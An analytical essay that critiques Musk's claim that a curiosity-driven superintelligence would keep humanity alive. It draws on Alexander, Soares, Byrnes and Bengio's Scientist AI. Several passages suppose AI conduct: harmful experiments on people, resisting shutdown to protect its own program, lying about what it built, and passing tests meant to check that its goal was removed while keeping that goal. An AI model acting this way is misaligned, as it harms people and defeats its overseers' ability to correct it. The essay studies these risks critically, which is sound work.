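Musk gave a fuller version of this argument on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026. xAI's mission is to understand the universe, and he argued that an AI with that aim would want more intelligence to exist, and more kinds of it. It would also want to see how humanity develops. In his view, wiping people out would free enough material for only a tiny number of extra robots, all much the same, and the AI would lose the information that people provide. Musk called these "only probabilities". He doesn't think people could stay in charge of something vastly more intelligent than they are, so he puts his hope in its values.

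Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed rewarding learning progress, has argued something similar in talks and essays. He expects curious AIs to be fascinated by life and by their origins in human civilization, at least until they fully understand them and there is no more learning progress to reward. He also expects most of them to move into space, where there is far more energy and material, and to take more interest in each other than in people.

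### More interesting than what?

Musk compares people with rocks, but a superintelligence would have many other options. Patel suggested to him that people might be less interesting than whatever an AI could turn them into. Musk replied that many copies of the same robot would be dull. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, asks why the AI wouldn't then vary the robots.

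Soares has also argued that keeping people around isn't an efficient way to satisfy curiosity. *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, part of the online supplement to his book with Yudkowsky, makes the same point. It adds that an AI could build other minds to study, and that the most fascinating possible minds would almost certainly not be human.

Scott Alexander replied to Musk on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, within days of the launch. *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023) notes that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and that this usually ends badly for the flies. It argues that an AI might find suffering more interesting than happiness, or let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. It might dissect a few thousand people to learn the basic principles and then run simulations. Even if it enjoyed watching people flourish,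 it would eventually know what happens when they do. It might then turn to other experiments, as scientists have sometimes done after building colonies of very happy rats.

These objections are based on different kinds of curiosity, so they don't all apply to the same AI. Information gain, which measures how much an observation changes an agent's beliefs, helps distinguish the objections.

### How many people a curious AI needs

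The best case for Musk's argument is that Earth receives only about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. If an AI used all the rest to learn 20 billion bits a day, it would give up about 9 bits a day by leaving Earth its sunlight, so it would learn more by keeping people alive as long as they taught it more than that.

This works much less well early on. An AI that still got half its energy from Earth would lose 10 billion bits a day by giving up that energy. People would be in the greatest danger while the AI was still confined to Earth.

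The 9 bits also have to be ones that the AI couldn't get in some easier way, and studying everybody is rarely the easiest way. Suppose that it wants to know the average of some human trait, such as how long people remember a face, and that it starts out as unsure about the average as people are different from each other. Under the usual bell-curve assumptions,

bits learned = ½ × log₂(1 + number of people studied)

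| People studied | Bits learned about the average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 5.0 |
| 1 million | 10.0 |
| 8 billion | 16.4 |

After the first thousand people, studying everyone else adds about 11 bits of information, while asking the same thousand people three new questions adds 15. An AI that wanted information and had limited resources would therefore ask a small group a great many questions before it needed to study anyone else.

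Some subjects, such as how a world economy or a global language changes, can only be studied in a population of billions. Alexander's answer is that the AI could simulate those people. To do this well, it would have to know how people behave, and it would then have little left to learn from real ones. If it couldn't simulate people well, it would have a reason to keep the real ones.

Musk's AI also wants to see what happens to humanity, and whether that counts as knowledge depends on how the AI treats chance. If an information-seeking agent understood people well enough, it might learn no more from next year's news than from flips of a fair coin. An entropy-seeking agent would still value the news, but it would value random noise more, because a person talking produces perhaps a few dozen unpredictable bits a second and a small electronic noise source can produce millions. Alexander raises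 the same problem when he says that an AI with the wrong definition of complexity might want to replace people with noise.

Designers could tell the AI that human history counts and noise doesn't. But they would be giving it a preference for humanity, the kind of value Musk hoped curiosity would make unnecessary.

### Watching, experimenting and clearing away

Sometimes an AI would learn most by leaving people alone, because interfering would change what it wanted to see. At other times, watching would teach it nothing. Two theories of how children learn language might predict the same thing for every child who grows up hearing speech. Observing a billion such children would not favour either theory, but raising a few children who never heard anyone speak might settle the matter. Linguists don't do this experiment because it would be monstrous, but the formula for information gain has no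 term for the harm to the children.

| What the AI could still learn from people | Best way to learn it | What would probably happen to people |
|---|---|---|
| New things every year, from ordinary life | Watching | The AI leaves them alone |
| Things that ordinary life never reveals | Experiments | Some become subjects |
| Almost nothing | None | They matter only for the resources they use and the trouble they can cause |

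An AI could also treat people in all three ways at once. It might watch the people of one country, experiment on a few thousand people from another, and want a third country's land for its computers.

People might get in the AI's way even if it found them interesting. They could switch it off, which would end its learning, or forbid experiments it wanted to run. Ring and Orseau argue that a knowledge-seeking agent has a reason to protect its own program. If so, it would also have a reason to take these powers away from people, which it could do without killing anyone.

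Because extinction is permanent, a knowledge-seeking AI would have one reason not to wipe people out. Orseau and colleagues found that an information-seeking agent avoids actions that would stop it learning. If the AI thought there was a 1% chance of someday needing a million bits that only living people could provide, keeping some alive would be worth an expected 10,000 bits. This gives it a reason to keep a breeding population, or possibly just good records, but much less reason to keep everyone.

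Valuing information gain also avoids one of the more alarming objections. Alexander imagines an AI that wants to know every fact about the solar system and destroys everything in it, so that nothing is left to be unsure about. Mowshowitz makes a similar point, that the easiest answer to where humanity will go is "nowhere". Suppose an AI knows 600 of 1,000 facts about a town. If it wants to know the largest possible share of existing facts, it can go from 60% to 100% by destroying the town. But an agent that wants information gain learns nothing from this, since it already knows what the result will be, and it loses the chance to learn the other 400 facts. The objection is a good reason to be careful about how an AI defines knowledge, though it doesn't apply to every definition.

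### Alive is not the same as well

On the podcast, Patel pointed out that people try to understand the universe but aren't trying to spread chimpanzees across it. Musk answered that people have set up protected zones for chimpanzees when they could have exterminated them. Patel asked whether this was the best people could hope for. Musk said he thought Grok, xAI's chatbot, would care about expanding human civilization.

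The chimpanzee example is weaker than it looks, because curiosity is only one reason people protect chimpanzees. Many people also like them and think it would be wrong to wipe them out. Researchers who were curious about chimpanzees also kept them in laboratories and infected them with diseases.

The supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book describes worse ways of being preserved. An AI that valued people as a historical record might keep their brains, or a digital file of how their atoms were arranged. If the AI wanted only the information, the file would be as useful to it as the person once the AI had learned everything the person could teach it.

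Even an AI that left people completely free might do nothing for them. If it wanted to see how humanity develops on its own, it would have no reason to cure a disease, and it might have a reason not to. From 1932 to 1972, doctors working for the United States Public Health Service watched syphilis progress in hundreds of Black men in Tuskegee, Alabama. The men were useful to the study as living subjects, but the doctors kept treatment from them even after penicillin had become the standard cure.

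A purely curious AI would care about people's welfare only when it affected its results. A zoologist who wants to know how healthy animals behave has to keep some animals healthy, and an AI studying people might likewise let some of them live very well. But their welfare would depend on the AI staying interested in how people behave when they are doing well.

Seeking the truth doesn't make an AI honest with people. Patel observed that physicists in Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union did excellent physics, and that an AI could get its engineering right while lying to people about what it had built. Musk replied that "reality is the best verifier". But a test flight would only show whether a rocket flies, not whether the AI had told anyone what it was for.

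### Curiosity among other values

Most scientists are curious but don't do harmful experiments on people, because they also care about people. The danger depends on how much weight an AI gives curiosity relative to everything else it cares about. Byrnes thinks that powerful AI will probably need a curiosity drive, but he considers the drive bad for safety for this reason. He imagines being in a burning house with an AI that cares about his welfare but is also very curious about how people behave when they are on fire.

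If the AI simply adds up its values, it does the experiment whenever

value of one bit × bits learned > harm done

If an AI valued one bit of information as much as 0.01 units of human wellbeing, it would not harm someone by 100 units to learn 500 bits, but it would to learn more than 10,000. A drive that looked weak while the AI did small experiments might therefore outweigh its concern for people once it could do very large ones. Human scientists have rules as well as feelings, and a rule against experimenting on people without their consent applies however interesting the results might be. Feelings did not stop the Tuskegee doctors, and most of the rules that would have stopped them came afterwards.

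An AI that cared almost entirely about knowledge but a little about people might leave them alone once it had most of the Sun's energy, because it would give up little knowledge by doing so. That concern would protect them much less while the AI still needed Earth.

A lot depends on whether developers can set these weights at all, and Alexander thinks that at present they can't. If xAI rewarded an AI whenever it acted curious, and the AI then searched for lost Mayan cities and sent probes to the moons of Neptune, nobody could tell from this which of many kinds of curiosity it had learned. Musk's fear that a moral AI might flip into its opposite is no reason to prefer a curious one, since a curious AI could also flip and start preferring moon dust to cities.

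Yudkowsky and Soares agree, and in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book* they point to Grok's behavior in 2025. After xAI told it not to avoid politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated, it called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. This is some evidence that asking an AI to seek the truth doesn't reliably make it do so, but poor evidence about what a strong drive for knowledge would do, since nobody thinks Grok had one.

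### Limits on the drive

Developers who use curiosity rewards could make them fade. Count bonuses already fade, but separately for each thing the agent visits, so an AI that had finished studying chimpanzees might move on to people.

Designers could cap the AI's total reward for learning. If the AI's final goal had the same cap, it would help most alongside some concern for people. Suppose that knowledge can be worth at most 100 points to the AI, and it is 99% sure that it has reached the limit. Taking over a city's power supply to check can raise its expected score by at most 1 point. If the AI values leaving the city alone at 2 points, it will do so. If it doesn't care about the city, even 1 point is a reason to take over the power supply.

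The cap also has to end up in the AI itself, but developers can only put it in the training program, and the trained policy may never represent it.

An AI may keep using resources after it stops exploring. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent* describes a superintelligence that wants to eat the tastiest possible cheesecake. It uses up a whole galaxy trying different kinds until it has almost nothing to gain from trying more, then turns the other galaxies into the best kind. It explores only to find better cheesecake, and only up to a point, but it would still be dangerous to anyone living nearby.

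Another approach is to use a curiosity drive early in training and remove it once the system reasons well enough to do without it. Turning off the curiosity bonus is easy, but removing its effects on the AI requires further training on tasks where useless investigation lowers the score, followed by tests, such as whether the AI will buy information that can't help it. An AI with knowledge as a final goal would have a reason to pass these tests while keeping the goal, so developers would have to remove the goal before the AI could do that.

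A variation is to keep the curious model in the laboratory and release only a student model trained on its solutions, like the one Punjwani and Goldblum trained. Nobody seems to have tested whether a drive for knowledge could pass from one model to another this way.

Alexander suggests putting obedience first. People can order an obedient AI to be curious and tell it to stop if it starts dissecting people, but they can't change their minds after building an AI whose final goal is to learn. He adds that an obedient AI can help with research on making AI safe, while a curious one might find insects more interesting.

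Musk might answer that nobody will be able to give orders to a superintelligence, whatever its makers intended. This is what the two disagree about. If Musk is right, the AI's own values matter most, so the objections to curiosity are very important. Mowshowitz quotes Rob Bensinger, who accepts the same premise but concludes that people could agree internationally not to build a superintelligence.

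### Knowledge without a knower who wants things

In 2025, Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, and his colleagues proposed a system called Scientist AI. It would explain the world from observations without acting in it to reach goals of its own. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, the same year to build the system.

The system has two parts. One proposes theories that could explain the data and gives them probabilities, and the other uses the theories to answer questions. Both are supposed to report how uncertain they are, so that the system doesn't confidently pick one theory when two fit the evidence equally well.

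A system like this could still use information gain. Researchers could ask which of ten experiments would best distinguish two theories of a disease, and it could calculate the expected number of bits from each. But it would only be answering their question, and it would not benefit if they ran the experiment. They could leave out any experiment that would hurt people and ask again.

Bengio and colleagues also suggest using Scientist AI to check on other AIs. Before an agent acted, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause serious harm, and block it if the probability was too high. A curious research agent would then need approval for its experiments from a system with no drive to learn the results.

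The main weakness is that people could easily turn it into an agent. Someone could ask it which action would most likely achieve a goal, take that action, report what happened and ask again. A program could do all this without a person, and companies that profit from agents would have a reason to write one. Bengio and colleagues recognize this problem, and a better design alone can't solve it.

Science also needs experiments. A system that only observes can't distinguish between theories that fit everything observed so far, so it would have to wait for people to act on its suggestions, and an agent with its own laboratory might learn faster. Alexander also doubts whether training can give an AI the goals its developers choose. The same doubt applies to training an AI to have no goals, especially if it has to become very good at planning experiments in order to recommend them.
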